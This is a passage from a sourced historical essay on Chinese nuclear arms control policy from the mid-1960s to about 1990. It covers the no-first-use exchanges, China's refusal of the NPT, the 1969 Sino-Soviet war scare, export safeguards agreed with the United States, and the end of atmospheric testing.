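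The statement ended with a call for a summit of all countries, as in 1963, but with a different agenda. Instead of the four first steps of 1963, the government now proposed only one, an agreement not to use nuclear weapons, which would bind the nuclear powers and "those countries which may soon become nuclear powers". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* describes China's stand across the two years as "consistent". The final aim was the same, but the government dropped an early test ban from the plan just as China started testing.

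Few governments accepted the invitation. Alexei Kosygin, the new Soviet premier, was the only leader of a nuclear state to answer favourably, according to the summary volume of an internal history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968). The Indian reply was caustic, and India's prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, began asking publicly who would protect countries like his. President Johnson did not answer Beijing, but he promised in a speech that states which did not seek nuclear weapons could count on American support against nuclear blackmail. President de Gaulle of France, whose government had recognised Beijing that January, tried to interest the Chinese in a conference of the nuclear powers and in verified cuts to missiles and bombers. China declined, although the conference would have included it as one of the five nuclear powers.

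### The exchange over no first use, 1965 to 1966

American diplomats had meanwhile been raising disarmament in their secret meetings with the Chinese in Warsaw. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *China Not Willing*, officials in Washington said in November 1965 that China always replied that the two governments must first settle the question of Taiwan.

Other governments were also trying to bring China into disarmament talks. Non-aligned leaders meeting in Cairo in October 1964 had called for a world disarmament conference, largely so that China could attend. In 1965 the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea, with only France abstaining, and asked for the conference to open by 1967. The United States was unenthusiastic but agreed to join a preparatory group that included China. The conference would have been fairly close to the meeting China had twice proposed, though with a wider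 agenda.

By then American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, China's ally and neighbour, and American troops were fighting in the south. Zhou Enlai told an interviewer on 10 April 1966 that a disarmament conference would only give the United States a "smokescreen of peace" for expanding the war. On 9 May China carried out its third test, using a device that contained thermonuclear material. F.A.S. Newsletter's *Chinese Announce 3rd Nuclear Test* (1966) reprinted the announcement, in which China accused the United States and the Soviet Union of collusion and repeated its pledge of no first use. The next day Zhou complained that the Americans had rejected China's proposals, attacked the two powers for negotiating on non-proliferation, and said that in these circumstances China had to test.

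Johnson at first rejected a mutual pledge because it looked like propaganda to cover the latest test, according to *U.S. Diplomacy Takes Wider View* (Reston, 1966). Critics called the rejection too negative, and the president told his ambassador in Warsaw, John Gronouski, to find out more. On 25 May Gronouski asked his Chinese counterpart, Wang Guoquan, whether China would consider a ban on nuclear tests "if it were linked to a non-first use agreement". Wang made no immediate comment. The two men were arguing about Vietnam at the time, according to the chapter on non-use in the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history (1968), which also prints Gronouski's question.

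On 3 June *The New York Times* reported the approach, and on 20 June the *People's Daily* answered publicly. It treated Gronouski's question as an American offer and called it a fraud meant to trick China into joining the 1963 treaty. The newspaper said China would not join that treaty under any circumstances or attend any disarmament conference, inside or outside the United Nations, according to The Press' *Limited Test Ban* (1966). A formal reply, which reached the American embassy in September, called the invitation to the preparatory group a "sheer swindle".

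China's leaders had some reason to doubt that a friendlier answer would have achieved anything. Gronouski had asked a question without offering anything, and his government was divided. In March the Joint Chiefs of Staff had opposed any promise of non-use, arguing that it would give up the deterrent effect of American nuclear superiority. Secretary of State Rusk had called China's 1964 proposal a "smokescreen", the same word Zhou later used about the Americans.

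But China also had a strong reason to refuse even a sincere offer. Reston pointed out that an end to testing would freeze its programme far below the level of the other nuclear powers. According to the Nautilus Institute's *1966 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000), China held two more tests before the end of 1966, one with a warhead carried by a medium-range missile and the other a second attempt at a thermonuclear weapon. On 17 June 1967 it exploded a hydrogen bomb, 32 months after its first atomic test. Giving up these advances for a mutual pledge of no first use would have been a poor trade, particularly as China had already made the pledge unilaterally.

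China's refusal to attend any conference is harder to explain by military need, since attending would not have obliged it to sign anything. The war in Vietnam may have been reason enough. Mao had also just launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against supposed enemies within the party that disrupted the whole government. Within a year or so, China had called home all but one of its ambassadors, and it had become dangerous for any official to suggest compromise with "imperialists".

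### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty was negotiated

American officials at first thought that a non-proliferation agreement would have to include China. During 1964, with a Chinese test approaching, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency proposed dropping this condition, and the State Department came to agree. By the time serious drafting began in 1965, the negotiators were trying to prevent other countries from following China in acquiring nuclear weapons, rather than to stop China itself.

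A committee of 18 nations negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in Geneva, with the United States and the Soviet Union as joint chairmen. China had not been invited, and France left its seat empty. The United States presented a draft in August 1965, and the Soviet Union presented its own a month later.

For most of the next two years the two chairmen argued about West Germany. The Soviets wanted a treaty that would rule out the multilateral nuclear force, while the Americans wanted to keep it possible. By the summer of 1966 the American agency had concluded that the force would not go ahead anyway. That autumn the two sides worked out language for the first two articles that barred giving nuclear weapons to an ally but allowed the United States to keep its own weapons on allied soil and train allied crews to use them in a war. This account comes from *China's Underwhelming Effort to Undermine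 NATO's Nuclear Deterrent* (Alberque, 2025), which was written to defend the legality of these NATO arrangements against recent Chinese criticism, but the American agency's history also describes officials taking care to protect them.

In August 1967 the chairmen submitted identical drafts of the treaty. The non-aligned members of the committee had argued in September 1965 that any agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons should be "coupled with or followed by" real steps to end the arms race and reduce stockpiles. The United States and the Soviet Union both resisted tying the treaty to other measures and agreed only to a general promise to negotiate.

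The General Assembly endorsed the text on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. According to the IAEA, the 21 states that abstained included France, India, Brazil, Argentina and Algeria. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July.

### The unequal bargain

The treaty text published by UNODA divides the world's states into two groups, which have different duties under the main articles:

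| Article | States without nuclear weapons | Nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| I | No duty | Must not give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a state without them to get them |
| II | Must not receive, make or seek help in making nuclear weapons | No duty |
| III | Must accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, and require safeguards on exports | Must require safeguards on exports to states without nuclear weapons, but need accept none at home |
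| IV | Keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and to share in its technology | The same |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament | The same |
| IX | Had not exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 | Had exploded one before that date |

Under the treaty, most countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and open their nuclear industries to inspectors in return for promises of access to civilian technology (Article IV) and disarmament talks (Article VI). Article I's ban on assistance covers only states without nuclear weapons, so the United States could go on sharing weapon designs with Britain.

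The cut-off date in Article IX meant that no government could become a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT by testing a bomb later. China qualified because it had carried out five tests by the end of 1966. Joining would also have given China the same veto over amendments as the United States and the Soviet Union, since Article VIII requires the approval of every nuclear-weapon state that is a party. The 1963 treaty had reserved that power for its three original parties.

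In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union offered China a recognised place among the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with no limit on its weapons programme, but China stayed out of the treaty for almost 24 years.

China's rejection of the treaty is hard to reconcile with any simple claim that it wanted status and joined treaties to get it. One reply is that China met the Article IX definition of a nuclear-weapon state whether it joined or not, so membership would have added little. Another is that two governments hostile to Beijing had drawn up the category without consulting it, so China may not have seen the title as an honour. But this second reply does not explain why China also turned down de Gaulle's proposal for a conference of nuclear powers.

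Chinese leaders also wanted standing in the Third World in these years. Zhan (2022), in *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)*, argues that China resisted the treaty because its foreign policy was to oppose "hegemony", meaning domination by the superpowers, and to side with the Third World. China claimed to speak for poor and unarmed countries, many of which resented the treaty, and joining as one of its privileged nuclear states would have lowered China's standing among them.

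France, another new nuclear power with the same formal rank as China, also refused to sign the treaty, even though it had a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and an open invitation to the talks. Exclusion therefore cannot fully explain China's refusal. But the French government said it would behave "exactly as the States adhering to the Treaty", according to the Arms Control Association, whereas China gave no such assurance.

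### China's objections

Peking Review (1968) called the treaty a "Nuclear Fraud Jointly Hatched by the United States and the Soviet Union" on the cover of its 21 June issue. The issue also celebrated the arrival in Beijing of Julius Nyerere, the president of Tanzania, whose government had voted against the treaty the week before. China had called the test ban a fraud in 1963, and it now repeated much of the same argument. It called the treaty discriminatory because it denied most countries what it permitted to a few. It also complained that the treaty set no limit on existing weapons, and that the nuclear powers had not even promised not to use them against countries that had none.

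The first two complaints described the treaty's text accurately. The United States had about 30,000 nuclear warheads in 1968, and the treaty did not require it to dismantle any of them. It is less clear that the discrimination was unjustified, because most governments without nuclear weapons decided that they would be safer if their neighbours did not have them either, and they could get that assurance only by accepting the same restriction. China's complaint of discrimination was also odd because the treaty discriminated in its favour. The Chinese government presented itself as speaking for others, and India, Brazil and the other non-aligned members of the Geneva committee had been making similar points without prompting from Beijing.

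The missing promise not to use nuclear weapons had been an issue in the negotiations. In February 1966 Kosygin offered to include a ban on using nuclear weapons against parties that had none on their territory. This would have protected Sweden, for example, but not West Germany, where American weapons were stationed. That November the General Assembly voted 98 to 0 for a paragraph calling on the Geneva committee to consider the proposal. The United States and France were among the four states that abstained. American officials then drafted a narrower promise, which would not have applied to a country taking part in an attack with the help of a nuclear power. The Soviets rejected it in January 1968, and the two chairmen agreed to leave the subject out of the treaty.

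In June 1968 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union promised to act through the Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened a non-nuclear party to the treaty with nuclear weapons. To Beijing, this would have looked like an offer to protect other countries from China, since India had wanted protection chiefly against China. Beijing also could not speak in the Council, because the rival government on Taiwan still occupied China's seat.

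China's charge of superpower collusion is partly right. The two chairmen wrote the treaty between them and then discouraged others from changing it much. Some American officials also hoped that arms control would divide the communist powers. A State Department paper of August 1965 listed worse relations between Moscow and Beijing, "with consequent benefit to the United States", among the advantages of a comprehensive test ban. But the evidence does not suggest that the NPT was aimed mainly at China. The hardest bargaining was over West Germany, and the treaty put no limits on China's weapons. The Soviets were still trying to spare Beijing's feelings as late as June 1965, when they abstained on a UN resolution urging every state to join the test ban. They said the resolution implied criticism of China, which was not there to reply.

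### Taiwan's signature

The government on Taiwan, which held China's UN seat as the Republic of China, signed the NPT on the day it opened, 1 July 1968, and ratified it in January 1970. For a time, the treaty had a Chinese party without nuclear weapons, while the government in Beijing, which had tested them, remained outside. Despite signing, Taiwan pursued a secret nuclear weapons programme, which American pressure later shut down, according to the Arms Control Association.

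Beijing now faced the same "two Chinas" problem as it had over the Partial Test Ban Treaty, though this was more a matter of principle than procedure. States could sign the NPT in Washington, London or Moscow, and both Britain and the Soviet Union recognised the People's Republic. This arrangement let governments that did not recognise one another join the same treaty, as East and West Germany did. China's leaders were unwilling to accept this for themselves, and the dispute over Taiwan would have made joining harder even if they had liked the treaty.

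The order of events again suggests that Taiwan was not the original cause of China's opposition to the treaty, since the *People's Daily* had been attacking the non-proliferation talks for years before any state could sign. Even so, Taiwan's place in the United Nations affected far more than one signature. Because Taiwan held China's seat, Beijing could not send a delegate to the General Assembly to vote against the treaty in 1968, while the other four nuclear-weapon states were all permanent members of the Security Council.

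### China's words and actions on proliferation

In these years China's leaders came close to saying that the spread of nuclear weapons was good. In their October 1964 statement they called their own bomb a "great encouragement to the revolutionary peoples of the world". Their argument about haughtiness applied to any country that opposed the United States, not only to China.

Chinese leaders did not apply this principle to every country. In the same statement, they denounced the multilateral force because it would put nuclear weapons "into the hands of the West German revanchists". The Soviets were pressing the same objection to proliferation in Geneva, and the treaty that China later condemned barred West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders also feared an Indian bomb, as Chen Yi had made clear to Pakistan's ambassador in 1963. In public they defended a right for anti-imperialist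 countries to arm themselves, but in practice they were careful even about that.

There is no good evidence that China gave nuclear weapons or bomb designs to anybody in the 1960s. Indonesian officials boasted in 1964 and 1965 that their country would soon test a bomb, and many foreigners suspected Chinese help, but no test followed. Albania, China's only ally in Europe, voted against the NPT, which China also opposed, but never acquired the bomb. According to a later Egyptian account, Libya sent an envoy to Beijing in 1970 to buy a bomb, and Zhou Enlai politely told him that it was not for sale and that Libya would have to make its own.

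China's caution might have come as much from practical concerns as from principle. It had few weapons and little fissile material to spare, and the Soviet Union's experience with China had shown the risks of arming an ally. Whatever its motive, China was already behaving much as Article I required of a nuclear-weapon state. It also described its testing as restrained. A pamphlet advertised in Peking Review (1965) said that China was conducting only "necessary" tests "within defined limits", to cope with American threats and to get nuclear weapons abolished.

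What China did about other countries' weapons had to change much less before it joined the NPT than its editorials of 1964 to 1968 suggest. China was refusing to bind itself, and to accept terms set by its adversaries.

### The war scare of 1969

In the spring of 1969 the Soviet Union, one of those adversaries, began to look as if it might attack. On 2 March Chinese soldiers fired on a Soviet patrol at Zhenbao, a small island in the Ussuri River on the disputed border, and killed about 50 men, according to *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001). The Soviets struck back on 15 March. Historians have suggested that Mao may have intended the Chinese ambush to deter Moscow after it invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, to answer the growing number of Soviet troops on the border, or to unite a country that the Cultural Revolution had left in disorder.

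If deterrence was the aim, it nearly failed. The Soviets wanted talks on the border and used threats to get them. A particularly bloody clash took place in Xinjiang on 13 August 1969. Five days later Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked William Stearman, a State Department specialist on Vietnam, how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear sites. In 1963 Harriman had taken a similar question to Moscow, but Khrushchev was not interested.

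American officials disagreed about what Davydov meant. The secretary of state, William Rogers, told President Nixon that his department considered the question a "curiosity" and put the chance of an attack at less than even. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in a margin that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly". Burr leaves open whether Davydov was helping to frighten the Chinese, testing the American response to a real plan, or both. Other Soviet officials were making similar remarks. The Soviet military attaché in Tehran said that his country would not hesitate to use nuclear weapons if China attacked in force.

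In June, the State Department's specialists had judged a Soviet strike unlikely because it could not "permanently remove the Chinese military threat". Robert Johnson had reached the same conclusion about an American strike in 1964. William Hyland, on Kissinger's staff, wrote that a limited Sino-Soviet war would be "by no means a disaster" for the United States and might solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons. Academic advisers to the State Department warned that China would suspect the Americans of helping Moscow, and urged the government to avoid "any whiff of collusion". Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, said as much in a public speech in early September.

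Both superpowers had signed the NPT a year earlier and had agreed in it to count China as a nuclear-weapon state. A Soviet representative nevertheless asked the Americans about bombing China's nuclear weapons. Zhou Enlai told a Pakistani visitor that summer that he feared a "preemptive attack", and that China would respond with a war that knew no boundaries. According to a Chinese magazine article summarised by Eisenman (2010) in *China Reform Monitor*, in October the army dispersed some 940,000 soldiers and 4,000 aircraft, officials moved archives out of the capital, and Mao left for Wuhan. The article, from a history magazine, also credits Nixon with intervening on China's behalf, but the American documents from that August and September support only the more modest claim that Washington refused to give Moscow any encouragement.

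It is hard to say how much China's bombs helped prevent a Soviet attack, because Soviet leaders had other reasons to hold back, including the prospect of an endless war against the world's most populous country. By the end of October 1969, the two governments were talking about the border again. China also conducted its first underground test that year, according to the Nautilus Institute's *1969 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000), and so began to master the only kind of test the 1963 treaty allowed.

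The scare did more to change China's attitude to the United States than any offer made in Warsaw or Geneva. According to the Wilson Center's *New Evidence on Sino-Soviet Rapprochement*, Beijing had already agreed unusually quickly in the autumn of 1968 to resume the stalled talks between ambassadors, and Mao had ordered the publication of Nixon's inaugural address early in 1969. By late August American diplomats were noticing more and more hints that China wanted better relations, often accompanied by warnings that the Soviets might be about to attack. By then Nixon was sending his own messages to Beijing through Pakistan and Romania.

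## 1971 to 1988: the UN seat and the first partial commitments

On 25 October 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing and expelled the Nationalist delegates. The seat carried permanent membership of the Security Council and a veto. The Assembly attached no conditions about nuclear tests or arms control treaties. Beijing's admission removed much of the force of Wang Bingnan's complaint, made in Warsaw in 1963, that a few powers were settling the world's affairs without China.

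China stayed outside the NPT for another twenty years after taking its UN seat in 1971 and went on calling the treaty discriminatory, which suggests that exclusion was not its main reason for rejecting it. Sha Zukang, who later led China's test-ban negotiators, told Heilmann (2016), in *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang*, that other governments had negotiated and ratified the NPT before China joined the United Nations. "Why should we join?" he asked. This helps explain China's resentment, but it explains the policy less well, because China did join other treaties it had not helped to write. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it acceded to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 in 1983.

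China compromised over Taiwan to establish relations with the United States. In the 1960s Chinese diplomats had insisted on settling the Taiwan question before anything else. President Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972, and the two governments established full relations on 1 January 1979. China accepted an American embassy even though the United States planned to keep selling arms to Taiwan. The two governments quarrelled over those sales until they reached a temporary compromise in August 1982.

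In return China gained a partner against the Soviet Union and access to American science. According to Hecker, about five scientific delegations a year travelled in each direction between 1972 and 1977, and the number of exchanges tripled in 1978. The United States, which had threatened China with nuclear weapons in the 1950s, was no longer China's main enemy. That removed much of China's original security reason for opposing arms control, yet it remained outside the NPT for 13 years after full relations began.

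### The first small commitments

China made its first binding promise about nuclear weapons in August 1973, when it signed a protocol to the 1967 treaty that makes Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone. In the protocol, the nuclear powers promise to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. China ratified it in June 1974.

The protocol required almost nothing new of China, which had already promised not to use nuclear weapons first and had no missile that could reach Latin America. But it made part of that promise legally binding. China probably found the protocol easier to accept than the NPT because developing countries had written the Latin American treaty for themselves. China also signed nearly five years before the Soviet Union, which must have added to the appeal. In 1987 it signed similar protocols for the South Pacific.

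China's leaders had their own reasons to worry about the spread of nuclear weapons. Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, notes that Zhou Enlai told several foreign visitors in 1971 that he feared Japan's growing economy would lead it to build a bomb, possibly with American help. Medeiros also cites a 1975 Brookings Institution study suggesting that China's campaign for no-first-use pledges was partly meant to discourage proliferation. Neighbours who did not fear a Chinese attack, and who saw little use in nuclear weapons, would have less reason to build their own.

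China made no further nuclear commitment for several years. Mao was ailing, and politics in Beijing were turbulent until after his death in September 1976. In 1978, China took part in the UN General Assembly's first special session on disarmament. But on 30 May, while the session was under way, the *People's Daily* attacked Soviet "fraud" over détente and disarmament and described the NPT as a conspiracy to preserve a nuclear monopoly. These charges had hardly changed since 1968, but their main target was now the Soviet Union.

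The special session created a new negotiating body in Geneva, now called the Conference on Disarmament, with 40 members. The chair rotated among all the members instead of being held by the two superpowers, and Medeiros gives this as the reason China supported it. The conference also worked by consensus, so it could not adopt a text over China's objection. China took its seat in 1980. Joining obliged China to send diplomats and explain its positions regularly, but not to limit its weapons. China had turned down invitations to disarmament conferences throughout the 1960s, so its decision to attend was a larger change than these obligations suggest.

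### Deng Xiaoping's priorities

By the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping was China's dominant leader. He wanted to quadruple the country's output in about twenty years, and he thought this required foreign science and technology, especially American. In 1985 he told the military leadership that a major war was unlikely for a long time. The government began to cut the armed forces by a million, and China's State Council Information Office (1995) later devoted a chapter of a white paper on arms control to the reduction. If war was not imminent, China could spend less on preparing for it and worry more about its relations with countries that could offer capital and technology.

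Deng's government wanted nuclear power from abroad, among other things. Electricity was so short in the early 1980s that, by one estimate, about a fifth of China's industrial capacity stood idle. The government hoped to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear generating capacity by 2000, which would also free oil for export, but it could not design or manufacture the reactors by itself.

China also wanted to put its large nuclear industry to civilian use. The industry employed between 100,000 and 150,000 people, almost all of them on military work, and the government ordered it to shift from 80 per cent military production to 80 per cent civilian. French, West German, Japanese and Soviet suppliers were competing for Chinese reactor projects. But most of their designs, apart from the Soviet ones, derived from American technology, and Medeiros writes that only American companies had ever transferred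 complete reactor plans to other countries. Those companies were eager to sell because orders at home had dried up after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station.

American law forbade reactor exports to China until the two governments had concluded a nuclear cooperation agreement. This gave Washington something to bargain with.

### The nuclear agreement with Washington

The talks began in the autumn of 1981 and broke down within a year. China was selling nuclear materials abroad and refused to require the buyers to accept international inspection. In February 1983 George Shultz, the American secretary of state, said publicly in Beijing that there would be no agreement unless this changed. The two sides resumed negotiations that July and held five rounds by the following April.

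China accepted limits on its nuclear exports almost immediately. It applied to join the IAEA, whose members approved the application in October 1983. It also promised to export nuclear goods only for peaceful purposes, to forbid buyers to pass them on without its consent, and to require IAEA safeguards on all of them. In agreements with Brazil and Argentina in late 1984 and early 1985, it imposed the terms it had refused to accept from the United States a few years earlier.

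China joined the agency on 1 January 1984. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives 1984 as the year, and *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2025), also from the ministry, confirms this and gives 1992 for accession to the NPT. Sha mistakenly told Heilmann that China joined the agency in 1980 and the NPT in 1993. He may have confused the agency with the Geneva conference, which China entered in 1980. He also recalled that Chinese officials at first regarded the agency as a "watchdog" for the interests of developed countries, but came to value its help in bringing their nuclear industry up to international technical standards.

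In January 1984 Premier Zhao Ziyang said in a toast at the White House, "We do not advocate or encourage nuclear proliferation." He added that China did not help other countries to develop nuclear weapons. The *People's Daily* printed his words, and the Americans treated them as official policy. The two governments initialled their nuclear cooperation agreement in April, when President Reagan was in Beijing.

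Reports then reached Washington that Chinese scientists had visited a Pakistani enrichment plant, and the Americans asked for firmer assurances. For a year the Chinese mostly repeated the same promise in new settings. In the spring of 1985 Richard Kennedy, the American ambassador for non-proliferation, brought Beijing a written summary of what the United States understood China to have promised. The Chinese refused to sign it, though Kennedy later said that they had accepted its contents orally. The two governments signed the agreement itself in July. Congress approved it in December, but on condition that the president certify China's good behaviour. Reagan was unwilling to do so, and the agreement was not put into effect.

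China had thus made promises about its nuclear exports to obtain American reactors, but did not get the reactors. The promises required a moderate sacrifice from its exporters, who had to give up customers wanting nuclear material without inspections at a time when the industry badly needed foreign currency. They also helped China in its negotiations with France and Britain, which expected at least minimum export controls. France later supplied the reactors for the Daya Bay power station near Hong Kong. According to Hecker, American government laboratories also trained Chinese scientists from 1984 to measure and account for nuclear material, and these scientists later set up China's own safeguards system.

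In 1985 China offered to admit IAEA inspectors to some of its civilian facilities, although neither IAEA membership nor the NPT would have required this of a nuclear-weapon state. It signed a safeguards agreement with the agency in September 1988, and the agreement came into force a year later. This slightly narrowed the inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states that China had long complained about. Medeiros reasonably argues that China gave up nothing by making the offer, since it chose the facilities and left out its weapons plants.

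It is debatable how much American pressure caused these changes. Medeiros believes it was decisive in the early 1980s, and the timing supports him, because China accepted safeguards on its exports within months of Shultz's warning. Nichols (1999) stresses in *Understanding China's Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* that pressure worked only when it fitted China's own priorities. The two views are compatible. Deng wanted reactors, so Washington could ask for promises in return, whereas it would have had little to offer Mao.

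Beijing's handling of the talks suggests that it saw the promises mainly as concessions it had to make to get what it wanted. It sent officials from the nuclear industry and the state science commission, but none of the foreign ministry's disarmament specialists. When China joined the IAEA, it put the Ministry of Nuclear Industry in charge of relations with the agency. The ministry also decided on nuclear exports and profited from them, and it did not have to consult the diplomats about its contracts.

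### Softer words about an unequal treaty

China continued to criticise the NPT in these years, but its statements about non-proliferation changed considerably. In early 1979 Deng criticised the treaty but no longer argued that more countries should have the bomb. In 1984, a few months after his toast in Washington, Zhao told the National People's Congress, China's legislature, that the treaty was discriminatory, but also that China did not favour, encourage or engage in proliferation. This was his first public statement of the new policy inside China. In January 1985 Li Peng, a vice premier, added that China had no intention of ever helping countries without nuclear weapons to develop them.

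Chinese officials still placed most of the responsibility on the superpowers. Qian Jiadong, China's disarmament ambassador, said in Geneva in June 1985 that it was "one-sided" to discuss only the spread of weapons to new countries. He wanted the word "proliferation" to include the growth of existing arsenals. Chinese leaders had used similar reasoning in the 1960s to defend the spread of the bomb, but by 1985 they used it only to argue that the United States and the Soviet Union should disarm first.

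China had accepted the aim of the Non-Proliferation Treaty but still did not join. Medeiros suggests that Deng held back because joining would have broken too obviously with Mao's policies while Deng was still consolidating power and pushing through controversial economic reforms. China also still wanted to speak for the developing world, which had been one reason not to join in 1968.

The argument about Mao's legacy is plausible for the first years of the decade, but less so later, when Deng had abandoned much more important parts of Mao's programme, including collective farming. A simpler explanation is that China lost little by staying out of the NPT. American negotiators urged it to sign, but when it refused they settled for IAEA membership and Zhao's promise. Congress objected to the help China might be giving Pakistan, and a signature alone would not have removed that objection.

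### The end of atmospheric testing

China conducted its last atmospheric nuclear test on 16 October 1980, sixteen years to the day after its first test. All its later tests were underground. From then on it followed the main rule of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which it had denounced as a fraud, without joining the treaty. It made no commitment to keep doing so until 21 March 1986, when Zhao announced that China would hold no more tests in the atmosphere.

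China could do this because it had learned to test underground, which the 1963 treaty had encouraged. Wang (2019), *Controlled Exchanges*, describes a report that Zhou Enlai commissioned in 1963 from Zhu Guangya, the physicist who organised the technical side of the bomb programme. Zhu called the test ban "a big scam", but he also recommended that China master underground testing quickly. Underground tests were easier to keep secret, spread less radioactive fallout and produced data that scientists could not get from open-air tests. Zhu's superiors put him in charge of organising them, and China carried out the first in 1969.

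China gave up much less by pledging in 1986 to end atmospheric tests than it would have by signing the treaty in 1963, when it had not yet tested a bomb. It still gave something up. According to Wang, Deng made the decision under international pressure and overruled the officials in charge of the weapons programme. They had managed without atmospheric tests for more than five years, so they probably wanted to keep the option of testing more than they needed the tests.

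China's reasons for making a pledge instead of signing the treaty can only be inferred. Joining would have meant accepting an agreement that its leaders had attacked for more than twenty years, written by three powers they had accused of betraying the world. It would also have given China a lower rank than those three original parties, which alone can veto amendments. By announcing the decision itself, the government could present it as a Chinese contribution to peace, without owing anything to the three powers. France had similarly moved its tests underground in the mid-1970s without signing.

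A pledge also left China with slightly more freedom than the treaty would have. Zhao's promise covered only atmospheric tests and left out the treaty's rule on debris from underground tests. China could drop the pledge at any time, whereas a party to the treaty must give three months' notice before leaving. These differences were minor because China did not intend to resume atmospheric tests. Taiwan mattered less than it had in 1963, because all three governments that accept signatures to the treaty had recognised Beijing by 1979. Pride and rank therefore seem to explain China's choice of a pledge over the treaty better than any military need.

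### The first arms control specialists

When China joined the Geneva conference in 1980, it had almost nobody who knew arms control. The foreign ministry set up a disarmament division in 1982 with a staff of about five, none of them specialists, and stationed small groups in Geneva and New York. In 1983 it appointed Qian Jiadong as its first disarmament ambassador. Qian had been a secretary to Zhou Enlai and senior leaders trusted him, but he had never worked on arms control.

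The armed forces and the weapons industry soon sent people as well. From about 1982 the General Staff's intelligence department posted officers to Geneva to follow the negotiations. In 1983 an information centre under the defence industry commission formed a working group of three to five people to give the diplomats technical advice. The Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the 351st Plenary Meeting* (1986) lists the eight members of the Chinese delegation on 27 March 1986, six days after Zhao's announcement. Besides Qian, they included Sha Zukang and Hu Xiaodi, who became two of China's leading arms control diplomats in the 1990s. Another was Li Daozhong, apparently the military researcher who helped edit China's first openly published book on arms control, which came out the same year.

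The scientists who designed China's nuclear weapons came to arms control later, though they had been meeting Americans for some time. In 1982, Hecker recalls, they allowed Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to visit the Lop Nur test site, which no Westerner had seen before. They asked him for help with the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Officials in Washington refused, saying that the NPT did not allow it, a doubtful reading since China was itself a nuclear-weapon state.

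The end of atmospheric testing gave the weapons scientists a reason to study arms control themselves. Wang argues that Zhu and his colleagues learned from Deng's decision how suddenly international politics could change their work. They expected the United States, whose weapon designs were approaching their theoretical limits, to push next for a ban on all tests. They wanted to anticipate such changes, a more defensive motive than a belief in disarmament, though some of them may have believed in disarmament too.

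Chinese scientists got a chance to discuss arms control with Americans through Wolfgang Panofsky, an American physicist who was advising China on a particle accelerator. Panofsky also chaired the arms control committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, which had held private talks with Soviet scientists since the early 1980s, and he wanted similar talks with the Chinese. On 23 May 1988 he met about thirty Chinese scientists and analysts in Beijing, accompanied only by an American student who took notes. In his diary he called the guest list "somewhat frightening" because it included people who worked directly on nuclear weapons. One of them, Yu Min, the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb, visited Los Alamos with four colleagues the following month.

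Zhu stayed away from the meeting, but his old friend T. D. Lee, a Chinese American physicist, arranged for him to have lunch with Panofsky. Zhu mentioned the "political sensitivity" of forming a Chinese counterpart to the American committee and promised to do his best. He had to get permission from the Central Military Commission, which controls the armed forces, before the formal talks could begin.

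Six Chinese participants met Panofsky's delegation in Beijing on 7 and 8 October. Hu Side, a weapons scientist who took part, later wrote that they reported to Zhu every night, and that Zhu suggested what to ask and what opinions to express the next day. The Chinese participants were hardly independent scholars, but Panofsky's committee kept its government informed too. A channel to the people who ran China's weapons programme was also more useful to the Americans than one to academics without influence.

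The Chinese scientists were open about wanting to continue testing. One scientist at the May meeting said that China needed tests to check the reliability of its weapons, and would prefer a yearly quota to a complete ban. In October Hu dismissed proposals to prohibit only tests above ten kilotons. He said that the difficult part of a hydrogen bomb was the "primary", the fission explosive that sets off the rest, and that its yield was usually below that limit. He wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their tests to between one and three a year.

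Officially, China would join nuclear arms control talks only after the superpowers had made deep cuts in their arsenals and stopped testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In private conversations on the last day in October, Chinese participants told the Americans that these conditions had softened considerably.

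## 1989 to 1992: the decision to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Eight months after those private conversations, on the night of 3 June 1989, the Chinese army shot its way into central Beijing to end the student protests in Tiananmen Square. It killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more. The United States stopped arms sales and high-level visits, the World Bank held back new loans, and Japan froze a large loan package. In February 1990 Congress passed a law that also suspended nuclear cooperation with China, though the 1985 agreement on that cooperation had never taken effect.

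China kept the nuclear commitments it had already made. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect three months after the June 1989 killings in Beijing. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China also joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons from the ocean floor in February 1991. China had no weapons there, so it did not have to remove any.

The end of the Cold War made China safer but also less useful to the United States. In the 1980s the Reagan administration had cared more about defeating the Soviet army in Afghanistan, with Chinese and Pakistani help, than about stopping Pakistan from building a nuclear bomb. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and in May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, visited Beijing to end his country's long quarrel with China. American officials then had fewer reasons to overlook what China was selling abroad.

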